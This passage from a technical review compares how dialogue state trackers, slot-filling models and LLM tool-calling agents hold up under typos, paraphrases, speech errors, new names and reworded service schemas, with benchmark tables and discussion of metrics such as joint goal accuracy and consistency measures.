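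These drops are partly due to the metric. The noise runs through whole conversations, and JGA carries every mistake forward. Suppose a tracker records each turn's details correctly 90 percent of the time on clean text and 80 percent on noisy text, and never repairs an error. By the third turn, its state is right 73 percent of the time on clean text and 51 percent on noisy text, so a 10-point gap per turn has grown to 22 points.

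The Combined score is less strict than JGA because a wrong slot counts only if it leads to the wrong place or to missing information. The two metrics differ most, proportionally, on speech errors, which lower SOLOIST's JGA by 16.4 points but its Combined score by only 5.7, its smallest drop on that metric. Peng and colleagues do not explain why speech errors do so little harm to the responses.

With new values in the reminder domain, SOLOIST reaches a JGA of 69.05 and GPT-2 reaches 28.28. On the same test, SOLOIST classifies 97 percent of intents correctly and GPT-2 51 percent. The earlier dialogue training makes a very large difference here, but SOLOIST still gets nearly a third of turns wrong in such a simple domain, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it is far from ready for service.

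### Why adversarial training helped with wording and hurt on out-of-domain turns

Peng and colleagues trained a second version of SOLOIST to withstand small disturbances. The method does not alter the text. It alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents words:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ of L(x + δ; θ) ]

In this formula, L is a loss, which is high when the model is wrong. For each training turn x, the inner step searches for the small change δ that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it still gives the right answer. Peng and colleagues mixed this with ordinary training on the large dialogue corpora and on the 50 dialogues.

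Every score in the table above rises, including the clean ones, but whether the model became more robust depends on the metric. Its JGA improves more on clean text (2.3 points) than on any noisy set, so the drop from clean to noisy text grows slightly in all five cases, for example from 12.9 to 13.4 points for paraphrases. By the Combined score, the model mostly became more robust. The drop shrinks from 11.2 to 7.9 points for paraphrases and also shrinks for the other rewordings and for typos, but it grows for speech errors.

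In state tracking, the gain is smallest on typos, at 0.6 points. One likely reason is that training with small changes to the embeddings helps with synonyms, which often have embeddings close to the original word's, while a typo can produce a very different input. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how a changed character can split a familiar word into rare fragments.

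Adversarial training lowers F1 on out-of-domain detection from 96.18 to 89.94. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to tolerate disturbances and so makes more false positive predictions. The training rewards it for giving the same answer to slightly different inputs, which is what an invariance test requires. But the model has to respond to differences to detect that a remark about the weather is unrelated to the booking. A model that ignores oddities may treat the remark as a strangely worded request.

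That is a conjecture, and Peng and colleagues report no test of it. F1 alone does not show whether the model misses more out-of-domain turns or wrongly flags more valid ones. The training data also included out-of-domain turns, which received the same treatment, so in principle the model could have become more tolerant in either direction. Still, the result is a reason not to tune a system on rewordings alone. Adversarial training raised SOLOIST's average over the robustness tests by almost 2 points, even though the model clearly did worse on one of them.

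### Slot-filling tests built from the same sentences

Several research groups reused RADDLE's noisy turns to test slot filling alone. The model labels one sentence at a time and keeps no record of earlier turns, so an error in one turn cannot affect the next.

In *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a test set this way called Noise-SF, which five graduate students labeled. Their models trained on 61,119 clean utterances from the same four MultiWOZ domains, so this is a full-shot test, although its noise comes from a few-shot benchmark. (This is a different Liu from the one behind LAUG.)

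| Test set | LSTM, slot F1 | BERT, slot F1 | BERT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8 | 96.2 | – |
| Paraphrase | 88.1 | 90.4 | 5.8 |
| Shorter | 85.9 | 87.7 | 8.5 |
| Wordier | 82.2 | 84.4 | 11.8 |
| Speech errors | 82.1 | 82.8 | 13.4 |
| Typos | 64.3 | 67.6 | 28.6 |

(The LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence word by word. The BERT model has an LSTM on top of BERT.)

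Even with a full training set, RADDLE's typos lower BERT's score by nearly 29 points. In the Amazon suite, misspellings lower a fine-tuned BERT's slot F1 on ATIS by only 8 points. The two tests include different kinds of typos. A program generated the Amazon misspellings, while RADDLE's workers wrote their own mix of abbreviations, dropped words and slips. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that RADDLE's typos mainly damage the slot values, so the workers seem not to have followed the instruction to leave those values intact.

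#### Does noisy training data help here?

Training LAUG's models on perturbed sentences raised their scores, but the same programs made both the training and test noise. Noise-SF avoids this problem because programs made its training noise and people wrote most of its test noise.

Random character changes in the training data raised the LSTM's score on typos from 64.3 to 76.3, recovering 38 percent of the loss. BERT recovered 36 percent of its loss. These gains are better evidence than LAUG's that a model can learn something general from artificial noise, though most of the loss remains.

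Imitating the way people reword sentences worked less well. Inserting random words during training did not improve the LSTM's score on wordy sentences (82.2 before, 81.9 after), presumably because people who ramble do not insert words at random. Adversarial training recovered about a third of the LSTM's drop in score on paraphrases and a tenth of its drop on typos, and SOLOIST showed a similar pattern. With BERT, the benefit on paraphrases disappeared.

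*DemoNSF* (Dong, Hui and colleagues, 2023) got further by adding three training tasks: restoring clean sentences from misspelled ones, filling in missing slot values, and telling clean sentences from noisy ones. It also placed two noisy examples with their answers before each input. With T5, a model that writes its answer as text, slot F1 rose from 62.43 to 76.63 on typos and from 79.55 to 85.20 on average over the five noisy sets.

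#### Several kinds of noise at once

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested mixed noise on SNIPS. A program added typos, swapped in synonyms and appended irrelevant text, first separately and then together. The LSTM scored 93.9 on clean sentences.

| Noise | Slot F1 | Expected if each noise takes its usual share |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 80.8 | – |
| Irrelevant text | 71.2 | – |
| Typos | 55.7 | – |
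| Synonyms and irrelevant text | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Typos and synonyms | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| Typos and irrelevant text | 38.5 | 42.2 |
| All three | 33.0 | 36.3 |

The last column estimates the score under mixed noise by assuming that each noise does the same proportional damage in a mixture as it does alone. Synonyms alone leave the model with 86 percent of its clean score, and typos alone leave it at 55.7, so the estimate for both together is 86 percent of 55.7, or 47.9. The real scores are always slightly lower than these estimates. For this model, then, tests of one noise at a time give a fair idea of what a mixture will do if the losses are multiplied, but the separate losses are not the worst case.

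### Language models with no training on the task

A large language model can attempt slot filling from instructions alone. *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* tests this with a dataset called Noise-LLM, which contains RADDLE's five kinds of noise, each on its own, and four mixtures of noise made from SNIPS. It compares two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, with PSSAT, a smaller model fine-tuned to resist noise.

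| Model | Clean F1 | Average over five kinds of noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSSAT, fine-tuned | 96.4 | 84.2 | 12.2 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 71.4 | 55.5 | 16.0 |
| ChatGPT, ten example sentences | 68.2 | 65.8 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT, ten example slot values | 74.1 | 67.2 | 6.9 |
| text-davinci-003, no examples | 43.1 | 37.9 | 5.2 |

Without examples, ChatGPT does worse on clean sentences than PSSAT does on noisy ones. The paper suggests that general training text prepared the models poorly for this domain. The format may also be part of the problem, since the task requires the exact boundaries and the dataset's name for each slot, and a model can interpret a sentence correctly and still get either one wrong.

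Ten examples in the prompt raised ChatGPT's noisy average by 10 to 12 points. These gains come from the best of twelve ways of choosing the examples, and the best appears to have been chosen by scores on the same test sentences. With the worst of the twelve, ChatGPT scored lower than it did with no examples. Choosing examples at random generally worked better than choosing those most similar to the test sentence. Mixed noise remained very difficult. On SNIPS with typos, speech errors and irrelevant text together, ChatGPT fell from 59.7 to 26.1.

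The scores for individual noise types are unreliable because each noisy set has only 30 sentences. If a model gets 60 percent of them right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 18 points either way. Slot F1 counts slots instead of sentences, but its uncertainty will be roughly similar.

Two papers with overlapping authors also report conflicting ChatGPT scores. *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* gives ChatGPT's lowest score, 40.65, for typos. In *DemoNSF*, Dong and colleagues list the same five scores in the same order but under differently ordered column headings, so 40.65 is the score for wordy sentences and 65.54 is the score for typos. Each paper interprets the scores according to its own headings. Typos were the hardest noise for every fine-tuned model in both papers, so the more likely explanation is a copying slip in *DemoNSF*. The discrepancy doesn't affect the averages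 in the table above.

All of these prompted scores date from 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so the scores are no guide to how a current model would perform. *Noise-BERT* (2024) also used the RADDLE-derived test set, again to evaluate a model trained for the task. More recent evidence on models not trained for the task comes from other tests, such as the 2026 intent classification study by Ganesh and colleagues, in which typos still lowered the accuracy of small open models.

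*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, also from 2026, tests reasoning instead of dialogue, but it controls the amount of noise, whereas RADDLE let its workers add as many typos as they liked. It damages 5, 10, 20 or 30 percent of the words by changing one character in each, so a reader can see how the harm grows with the amount of noise.

### Can few-shot and full-shot drops be compared?

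Comparing SOLOIST's 30-point loss from typos with BERT's 2.4-point loss from LAUG's word perturbation cannot show that small training sets make systems fragile, because the two results also differ in noise, task, metric and model.

LAUG offers a closer comparison. Liu and colleagues ran the same four perturbation methods on MultiWOZ, which has 8,438 training dialogues, and on Frames, which has 1,095. Frames is much smaller, but it still has about 22 times as many dialogues as RADDLE allows per domain, so it is not few-shot by any usual standard. The perturbed score is the average over the four methods.

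| Model | Frames, clean to perturbed | Points lost | Share lost | MultiWOZ, clean to perturbed | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.82 to 72.78 | 6.04 | 7.7% | 93.40 to 86.95 | 6.45 | 6.9% |
| ToD-BERT | 80.61 to 74.08 | 6.53 | 8.1% | 93.28 to 87.14 | 6.14 | 6.6% |
| GPT-2 | 78.78 to 71.50 | 7.28 | 9.2% | 91.53 to 84.66 | 6.87 | 7.5% |
| MILU | 74.15 to 66.86 | 7.29 | 9.8% | 91.33 to 84.28 | 7.05 | 7.7% |
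| CopyNet | 67.84 to 60.17 | 7.67 | 11.3% | 90.97 to 80.34 | 10.63 | 11.7% |

Whether BERT looks more robust on MultiWOZ, where it has more training data, or on Frames depends on how the loss is measured. It loses slightly more points on MultiWOZ but a slightly larger share of its score on Frames. It looks far less robust on MultiWOZ if the distance from a perfect 100 counts as error. Perturbation nearly doubles that error on MultiWOZ, from 6.60 to 13.05, but raises it by only 29 percent on Frames, from 21.18 to 27.22.

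All of these measures are valid. Points lost show how many more mistakes a company can expect per hundred, and relative loss shows how much of its original performance the system keeps. Growth in error is most sensitive when the original score is near the top of the scale, because a few extra mistakes can then multiply a small error count.

Even with an agreed measure, comparing Frames with MultiWOZ would not isolate the effect of training size. Frames covers two domains and 12 intents, while MultiWOZ covers seven domains and five intents. Frames also has shorter user turns and a smaller test set (137 dialogues, compared with 1,000 in MultiWOZ). Liu and colleagues used a version of MultiWOZ with corrected labels, which alone raises the clean score. LAUG generated new noise for each corpus, so the perturbed sentences differ.

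One contrast in the LAUG results looks like an effect of data size. When Liu and colleagues added perturbed sentences to the training data, BERT's score on disfluent sentences rose by about 7 points on both corpora. Its score on misrecognised speech rose by 7.5 points on MultiWOZ but by only 1.7 on Frames, the smaller corpus. MILU, CopyNet and ToD-BERT show the same gap on speech. Disfluencies follow a few patterns, which a small corpus can illustrate fully, but misheard words vary from case to case, so a model may need many examples to learn from them. Other differences between the corpora could also explain part of the gap.

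#### The same noise at two training sizes

RADDLE and the tests derived from it share a source of noisy sentences, which removes one of the confounds. Both include results for GPT-2, but Peng and colleagues gave it 50 dialogues per domain and measured JGA, while Dong and colleagues fine-tuned it on a full slot-filling training set and measured F1.

| Noise | 50 dialogues: JGA points lost | Share lost | Full training set: F1 points lost | Share lost |
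|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 9.2 | 23% | 9.7 | 10% |
| Shorter | 11.7 | 29% | 12.4 | 13% |
| Wordier | 10.1 | 25% | 14.9 | 16% |
| Speech errors | 9.1 | 22% | 17.6 | 18% |
| Typos | 18.2 | 45% | 35.2 | 37% |

On every kind of noise, the fully trained model loses more points, but the few-shot model loses a larger share of its score. The few-shot model started with only 40.5 points, so it could not have lost many more. Its larger share of losses may also come from the metric instead of the amount of training data, because JGA accumulates errors and slot F1 does not.

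The ranking of the noise types is safer to compare than the size of the drops, since each column uses a single metric. Typos do the most damage in both columns, and also to SOLOIST, with 50 dialogues per domain, and BERT, with 61,119 utterances. More clean training data evidently raises the starting score without making a model better at handling misspelled words. Speech errors rank less consistently, hurting GPT-2 least in the few-shot test and second most in the full-shot test.

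An experimenter could isolate the effect of training size by fine-tuning one model on, say, 50, 500 and 8,438 MultiWOZ dialogues and scoring each version with the same metric on the same noisy test set. Liu and colleagues ran a related test, varying the amount of *perturbed* training data from a tenth of the original set's size to four times its size. BERT stopped improving at about half the original size, while GPT-2 kept improving. *CGoDial*, by Dai, He and colleagues, covers both noisy users and scarce labels in one Chinese benchmark, and its 96,763 dialogues are enough to test the full range of training sizes.

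## Do dialogue state trackers cope with new goals, new names and new service descriptions?

LAUG and RADDLE mostly change how users phrase a request and leave the user's goal unchanged. Once deployed, a dialogue state tracker must also handle unusual combinations of requests, names absent from its training data, and service descriptions that developers have rewritten. Trackers from 2019 to 2022 lost accuracy on all of these. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language-model agents lose less accuracy with reworded descriptions, though the rewording in those tests was mild.

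### How CoCo gives the user a new goal

MultiWOZ's test data contain very little that is new. Li and colleagues checked seven slots that hold names of places, such as hotels and train destinations, and found that 95.6 to 99.5 percent of the test values also occur in the training data. Slots also occur together at similar rates in both sets. When users give the size of their party in a restaurant booking, the day makes up 38.8 percent of the accompanying details in the training data and 36.9 percent in the test data, while the type of food makes up about 2 percent in both. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a tracker would handle a rare combination, such as a request for a Chinese restaurant for eight people.

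CoCo, a test built by Li and colleagues, replaces the user's latest turn with one that asks for something else but still fits the conversation. Suppose a user has asked for a restaurant in the centre and now adds that the food should be British and the booking for 18:00. CoCo can drop a slot from this turn (the time), change a value (another cuisine) and add a slot (a table for two). New values come from a prepared list, and a second list sets which slots can appear together.

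A language model then writes several candidate sentences for the new goal. Li and colleagues trained it on real MultiWOZ turns, each paired with the system's previous turn and the slots the user gave. One filter rejects any candidate that leaves out a required value, such as the party of two. A second filter, a BERT classifier, rejects candidates that mention a slot outside the goal, such as a booking time. The language model tends to add booking times because they often occur with party sizes in its training data. Finally, a rule replaces the original turn's slots in the correct dialogue state with the new ones.

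When no candidate passes, a variant called CoCo+ swaps the slot values in the original sentence. It keeps any value that the system mentioned, because changing the system's recommendation could make the conversation incoherent.

Incorrect labels do not seem to explain the results. Three people checked 100 turns of each kind, and the generated sentences matched their labels more often than MultiWOZ's own sentences did (96 percent for rare slot combinations, 85 percent for the originals). The sentences with rare slot combinations sounded human 82 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the originals, but 100 turns of each kind are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

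### How much of the loss comes from new names?

Li and colleagues tested three trackers from 2019 and 2020. TRADE generates values with a network that can also copy words from the conversation. SimpleTOD is a GPT-2 model that writes the state as text, and TripPy mostly copies values from the conversation or from its own earlier predictions. On CoCo+ with outside names and rare slot combinations, joint goal accuracy (JGA) fell from 49.4 to 18.6 percent for TRADE and from 61.3 to 35.5 percent for TripPy.

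The drop in TRADE's overall score understates CoCo's effect, because CoCo doesn't change turns where the user adds nothing to the state. TRADE's correct answers on those turns account for 13.8 points of its score. The other turns contributed 35.6 points before the change and 4.8 after it, so TRADE lost about 87 percent of its correct answers on them.

Most of this loss seems to come from the names. When Li and colleagues changed only the slot values, using names that appear in the MultiWOZ test set but not in the training data, JGA fell by up to 11.8 points. Names from outside MultiWOZ, such as hotels listed on Wikipedia, lowered it by about 10 more points on all three trackers. New names therefore lowered JGA by roughly 20 points without any change in which slots the user combines. Unusual slot combinations added to the loss, and the rarer the combination, the lower the score.

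CoCo rewrites only the latest turn and keeps the earlier ones, so its drops, unlike RADDLE's, reflect trouble with a single sentence.

When Li and colleagues added CoCo+ conversations to the training data, with a different set of outside names, TripPy's score on the hardest test rose from 35.5 to 56.2. As with LAUG, the same program generated the training and test material, which inflates the result. But TripPy also improved from 61.3 to 62.6 on the original test set, which people wrote, so it probably learned a little more than the generator's style.

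### Why paraphrase cost 2 points in one test and far more in others

Li and colleagues also reported that paraphrasing lowers JGA by at most 2 points. That is hard to reconcile with RADDLE, where workers' paraphrases lowered SOLOIST's score by 12.9 points, or with *Know Thy Strengths* (Cho, Sankar and colleagues, 2021, revised 2022). Its toolkit, CheckDST, reuses LAUG's paraphrases. TripPy tracked 62.3 percent of the original turns correctly, but it got both the original and the paraphrase right in only 36.2 percent of cases.

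The groups differ mainly in how much of the sentence they rewrote. Li and colleagues translated it into German and back, then ranked the results by the translation models' confidence in the round trip, which probably favours literal versions. They kept the user's original words if no candidate contained the right slot values, and they left turns that add nothing to the state unchanged, so part of their paraphrased test set is identical to the original. LAUG has a language model write a new sentence, which changes about 74 percent of the words. Cho and colleagues explain the conflict in the same way.

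A measurement from another benchmark supports this. When Lee and colleagues reworded service descriptions, back-translations scored 34.1 BLEU against the originals, while human-written versions scored 7.9 (a higher score means more shared wording). They back-translated through Mandarin, Korean and Japanese, which they chose because these languages are hard to translate. Back-translating through German would presumably have changed the wording even less.

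Two smaller differences also widen the gap. CoCo paraphrases one turn at a time, while Cho and colleagues describe a perturbed input as one with a paraphrased dialogue history. Their figure of 36.2 also requires two correct answers, so TripPy's accuracy on the paraphrases alone could be higher, and paraphrasing lowered it by at most 26 points. Still, the result of "at most 2 points" applies only to light rewording and doesn't show that a tracker can follow a user who phrases the whole request differently.

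### Two trackers with the same accuracy

CheckDST requires two correct answers because a drop in average accuracy can hide inconsistency. Some perturbed turns are easier than the originals, and a tracker's gains on those can cancel its losses elsewhere. Cho and colleagues therefore define *consistent* JGA:

cJGA = (1/n) × Σ 1[ f(zᵢ) = 1 and f(z̃ᵢ) = 1 ]

Here zᵢ is an original turn with its history, z̃ᵢ is the perturbed version, and f is 1 if the tracker gets the entire state right. The bracket is 1 if the tracker gets both versions right and 0 otherwise. The measure works for invariance tests, such as paraphrases, and for directional tests, such as new names.

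Suppose two trackers each see ten turns and a perturbed version of each:

| Tracker | Original turns right | Perturbed turns right | JGA, original | JGA, perturbed | Right on both | cJGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6 | 1–6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1–6 | 0.6 |
| B | 1–6 | 5–10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 and 6 | 0.2 |

Neither tracker's joint goal accuracy drops. Tracker A fails on four of the turns in every wording, whereas most of tracker B's successes depend on the wording.

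Cho and colleagues prove an upper bound, with JGA′ for accuracy on the perturbed set:

cJGA ≤ min{ JGA, JGA′, 1 − |JGA − JGA′| }

The last term is redundant. If JGA is the larger accuracy, the last term equals JGA′ + (1 − JGA), which is never below JGA′, so the upper bound is the lower of the two accuracies. (For accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, the paper's appendix gives an upper bound of 0.75, but its formula gives 0.6.) The lower bound is JGA + JGA′ − 1, because two large sets of correct turns have to overlap. For tracker B in the example, the lower bound is 0.2, so the tracker is as inconsistent as it can be at that accuracy.

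The ceiling makes it hard to use cJGA to compare trackers with different clean scores, since an inaccurate tracker gets a low cJGA even if the perturbation rarely changes its answers. Dividing cJGA by JGA avoids this by giving the share of a tracker's correct answers that remain correct after the perturbation.

### Copying a value or writing it out

Cho and colleagues ran CheckDST on MultiWOZ 2.3 with two kinds of tracker. TripPy and ConvBERT-DG mark where a value begins and ends in the conversation and copy it, or choose one from a fixed list. The others, including SOLOIST, write out the state word by word. SOLOIST here uses the language model BART instead of its usual GPT-2. Each figure is the median of five training runs.

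| Tracker | Method | JGA | Paraphrase, cJGA | Disfluency, cJGA | Scrambled names, cJGA | JGA where coreference matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | Copies | 62.3 | 36.2 | 27.7 | 16.5 | 37.0 |
| ConvBERT-DG | Copies | 62.0 | 35.9 | 29.5 | 16.2 | 36.6 |
| BART-DST | Writes | 52.5 | 43.0 | 36.5 | 9.8 | 25.5 |
| SOLOIST | Writes | 54.8 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 10.7 | 30.4 |
| MUPPET-DST | Writes | 54.9 | 45.4 | 39.1 | 7.8 | 29.9 |
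| PrefineDST | Writes | 55.7 | 46.1 | 41.8 | 11.0 | 30.5 |

The trackers that copy have the best plain JGA and the worst scores on paraphrase and disfluency. TripPy keeps 58 percent of its correct answers when LAUG paraphrases the text and 44 percent when the text is disfluent, while SOLOIST keeps 81 and 70 percent. Both lose most of their correct answers on scrambled names, where TripPy does slightly better, keeping 26 percent to SOLOIST's 20. Choosing a tracker by its place on the MultiWOZ leaderboard would have favored TripPy, even though it handles ordinary variation in how people talk much worse.

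TripPy's clean score also benefits from a supplied list of corrections for typos in the training data. Cho and colleagues point out that this gives TripPy an unfair advantage over trackers that have to learn the corrections themselves.

It is less clear why copying goes with weakness on paraphrases, and Cho and colleagues call the result surprising. Their comparison of checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, offers a partial explanation. For both kinds of tracker, JGA kept rising with more training, but robustness improved mostly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then levelled off or declined. Researchers normally keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out MultiWOZ data, which favours a model closely fitted to the way MultiWOZ's users write.

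#### Invented values and references to earlier turns

CheckDST also counts two kinds of failure that need no perturbation. One is the hallucinated value, a name that the tracker puts in the state but that never occurs in the conversation, as when the user asks to leave from London and the tracker records Cambridge. TripPy and ConvBERT-DG score 100 percent for factuality because they can only copy names from the conversation. On the original text, 94.9 percent of SOLOIST's names come from the conversation. With scrambled names, SOLOIST's share falls to 81.1 percent and MUPPET-DST's falls to 68.4 percent.

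A tracker can have a perfect factuality score and still get the state wrong. Cho and colleagues examined scrambled names that an early checkpoint had tracked correctly but the final one had not. In over 80 percent of these cases, the copying trackers left the slot empty. For a restaurant called "osdi jkal", TripPy's final checkpoint recorded no name, while BART-DST wrote "osjkal". Both errors count equally under JGA, but an empty slot is probably the better failure in practice, since the system can ask again, whereas a garbled name may make it search for a restaurant that does not exist.

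Coreference means referring to something through an earlier mention. A user who has booked a restaurant for Tuesday may ask for a train "on the same day as the restaurant booking", and the tracker has to record Tuesday for the train. All six trackers score around 25 points lower on such turns than overall. The copying trackers do better than the others on these turns, and Cho and colleagues attribute this to TripPy's shorter input, in which the previous dialogue state replaces most of the conversation.

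#### Are scrambled letters a fair stand-in for new names?

CheckDST makes unseen names by shuffling the letters of existing ones, so Cambridge becomes "mbadgceir". Cho and colleagues did this rather than take real names from another dialogue corpus because SOLOIST had already been trained on the obvious corpus to use, so its names would not have been new to that model.

Shuffling guarantees that no tracker has seen the name, but it also removes what makes a name recognisable. Liverpool may be missing from a tracker's dialogue data, but it appears many times in the underlying language model's training text, so the model can identify it as a city. A shuffled string is split into rare fragments, much like the misspellings and capitals that BERT handled poorly in the Amazon suite.

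Results differ when the new names are real. In CoCo, the Wikipedia names hurt TripPy and SimpleTOD almost equally, although TripPy copies values and SimpleTOD generates them. In RADDLE, where the new values were realistic, SOLOIST's extra dialogue training gave it a very large lead over GPT-2. With scrambled names, SOLOIST was less than one point ahead of plain BART-DST. The comparison is loose because these tests use different domains and underlying models, but it suggests that scrambling names keeps models from using what they learned in pretraining.

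PrefineDST's results fit this reading. Cho and colleagues trained it on eight other tasks before MultiWOZ, including question answering and paraphrase recognition, hoping to improve the skills that CheckDST had shown to be weak. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than BART-DST on paraphrase and disfluency, but only 1.2 points higher on scrambled names, even though several of the eight tasks involve copying exact words from a text.

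The scrambled names are a reasonable test for booking references and number plates, which are arbitrary strings, but they probably exaggerate the difficulty for hotel and town names.

### SGD-X rewrites the service, not the user

The tracker also has to understand the schema, which is text written by a service's developer. *Schema-Guided Dialogue* (SGD) is a Google corpus built for trackers that read schemas. It has over 20,000 conversations in 20 domains, according to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026). MultiWOZ is less suited to such trackers because, as *Span-Selective Linear Attention Transformers for Effective and Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) notes, its test set has no unseen services. Only 6 of the 21 services in SGD's test set occur in training, according to *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking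 via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking* (2023).

The unseen services are less new than they sound. Lee and colleagues found that 71 percent of the intent names and 65 percent of the slot names in these services exactly match names in the training schemas. The descriptions also follow a house style, whereas real services have many authors with different habits. For example, every description of a yes-or-no slot starts with "Boolean flag" or "Whether".

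To make SGD-X, Lee and colleagues recruited more than 400 workers on Mechanical Turk. Some saw only a schema element's description and invented a name for it, while others saw only the name and wrote a description. Most never saw the text they were replacing, so they couldn't imitate its wording. The researchers vetted the results and kept five versions of each name and description. They ranked these by distance from the original, using character edits for names and shared words for descriptions. Version v1 of each schema combines the closest wordings and v5 the most distant. On average, only 8 percent of the slot names and 2 percent of the intent names in the new test schemas also appear in the original training schemas.

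SGD-X is an invariance test because the conversations and the values to be tracked stay the same. A tracker is trained on the original schemas and then predicts the state of each test turn five times, once with each version of the schemas.

#### Measuring sensitivity

Lee and colleagues report the average JGA over the five versions, along with a measure they call schema sensitivity:

SS = (1/|T|) × Σ over turns t of ( sₜ / x̄ₜ )

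T is the set of test turns, x̄ₜ is the tracker's mean score on turn t over the five versions, and sₜ is the sample standard deviation of those five scores. With JGA each score is 0 or 1, so the ratio for a turn depends only on how many versions the tracker got right:

| Versions right | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
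| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 2.24 |

If all five answers are wrong, the ratio is 0 divided by 0. Lee and colleagues imply in their discussion that such a turn counts as perfectly stable, with a ratio of 0.

If a tracker is tested on four turns, each under five versions, and gets them right under 5, 4, 1 and 0 versions respectively, its average JGA is 10 correct out of 20, or 50 percent. Its sensitivity is (0 + 0.56 + 2.24 + 0) / 4 = 0.70, which the paper's tables would show as 70. A tracker that gets two of the turns right under every version and the other two under none also has an average JGA of 50 percent, but its sensitivity is 0.

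The sensitivity measure can make progress on hard turns look like instability, because a tracker that improves from no correct answers on a turn to one gets the largest possible penalty for that turn. Lee and colleagues expect JGA to be the primary metric and sensitivity a supplement, which seems right.

#### What the two trackers lost

Lee and colleagues tested SGP-DST and T5DST, two of the best trackers of the time. SGP-DST combines four BERT models, and T5DST is a T5 model that generates the value of one slot at a time.

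| Tracker | Services | JGA, original schema | JGA, average of v1–v5 | Points lost | Share lost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGP-DST | All | 60.5 | 49.9 | 10.6 | 17.6% | 51.9 |
| SGP-DST | Seen in training | 80.1 | 60.7 | 19.4 | 24.3% | 51.5 |
| SGP-DST | Unseen | 54.0 | 46.3 | 7.7 | 14.3% | 52.0 |
| T5DST | All | 72.6 | 64.0 | 8.6 | 11.9% | 40.4 |
| T5DST | Seen in training | 89.7 | 79.3 | 10.4 | 11.6% | 31.9 |
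| T5DST | Unseen | 66.9 | 58.9 | 8.0 | 12.0% | 43.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of 12 to 18 percent, is a share of the original score and not a number of points. On the worst version the trackers lost 28 and 19 percent. SGP-DST lost most on the services it had trained on, which suggests that it had partly memorised their exact wording. (Its authors reported a JGA of 72.2 on the original schemas, but Lee and colleagues could reproduce only 60.5.)

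Small schema edits caused errors. When a user asks for the weather in Portland, T5DST correctly fills the slot "city", described as "Name of the city". It leaves the slot empty in v1, where the name is "city name" and the description is "Name of place". In another conversation, the user wants to pay by Visa, and the v5 schema calls the slot "money withdrawal source". T5DST fills it with "app balance" instead of "credit card". Lee and colleagues suspect that the word "withdrawal" caused the error, because it appeared in T5DST's training data in a banking service that also deals with balances.

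Training on more varied wording recovers much of the loss. Lee and colleagues used Google Translate to back-translate the training schemas through three languages, which raised T5DST's average from 64.0 to 70.8, close to its 72.6 on the original schemas. SGP-DST gained less, rising from 49.9 to 54.1. Both models improved even though the translations were not very good (one turned "amount" into "sheep"). Training on the workers' rewordings raised the averages to 73.3 for T5DST and 66.2 for SGP-DST, but those are upper limits, because services that occur in both training and test are then worded identically.

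Back-translating service descriptions is a weak test of robustness, as back-translation was in CoCo. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier study by Cao and Zhang in which back-translated descriptions barely lowered the scores of schema-guided trackers.

### Rewording the tools of a language-model agent

An agent chooses tools by reading their names, descriptions and parameters, which serve the same purpose as a schema. Two tests from 2026 reworded this text, and performance fell slightly in both.

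*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 perturbations to 199 single-turn tasks and tested 21 models, mostly open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It groups reworded tool and parameter descriptions with typos and paraphrases in the user's request. Average accuracy across this group fell by 0.9 to 4.9 points depending on the model, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The average could hide a larger loss from reworded descriptions alone, but not a dramatic one unless the other perturbations in the group had almost no effect.

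The second test separates the changes. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 300 dialogues that each require one tool call:

| Change to the tools | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples and marketing text in descriptions | 76.0 | 74.7 | 1.3 |
| Renamed or reordered parameters | 76.7 | 76.0 | 0.7 |
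| One extra, similar tool | 75.7 | 71.0 | 4.7 |
| All of these | 76.3 | 71.3 | 5.0 |

With 300 dialogues, 1.3 points is four dialogues and 0.7 points is two. The "before" column should be constant but varies by a point between runs, so the losses from descriptions and parameters are indistinguishable from zero.

These losses are well below the 8.6 and 10.6 points that T5DST and SGP-DST lost on SGD-X, possibly because of how the trackers were trained. Lee and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on schemas in a single style had reduced their trackers' general language ability. A general-purpose agent usually isn't fine-tuned this way, so it has no single style to overfit.

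But the agents also had an easier test. In a published example from *AgentRobustBench*, "Name of the game" becomes "Title of the game", and "retrieve" becomes "obtain" in a tool's description. These edits are closer to back-translation than to SGD-X, whose writers mostly worked without seeing the original. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added distracting text to the descriptions instead of paraphrasing them. Their unmodified dialogues also offer the model exactly one tool, so a changed description could not lead it to choose the wrong one.

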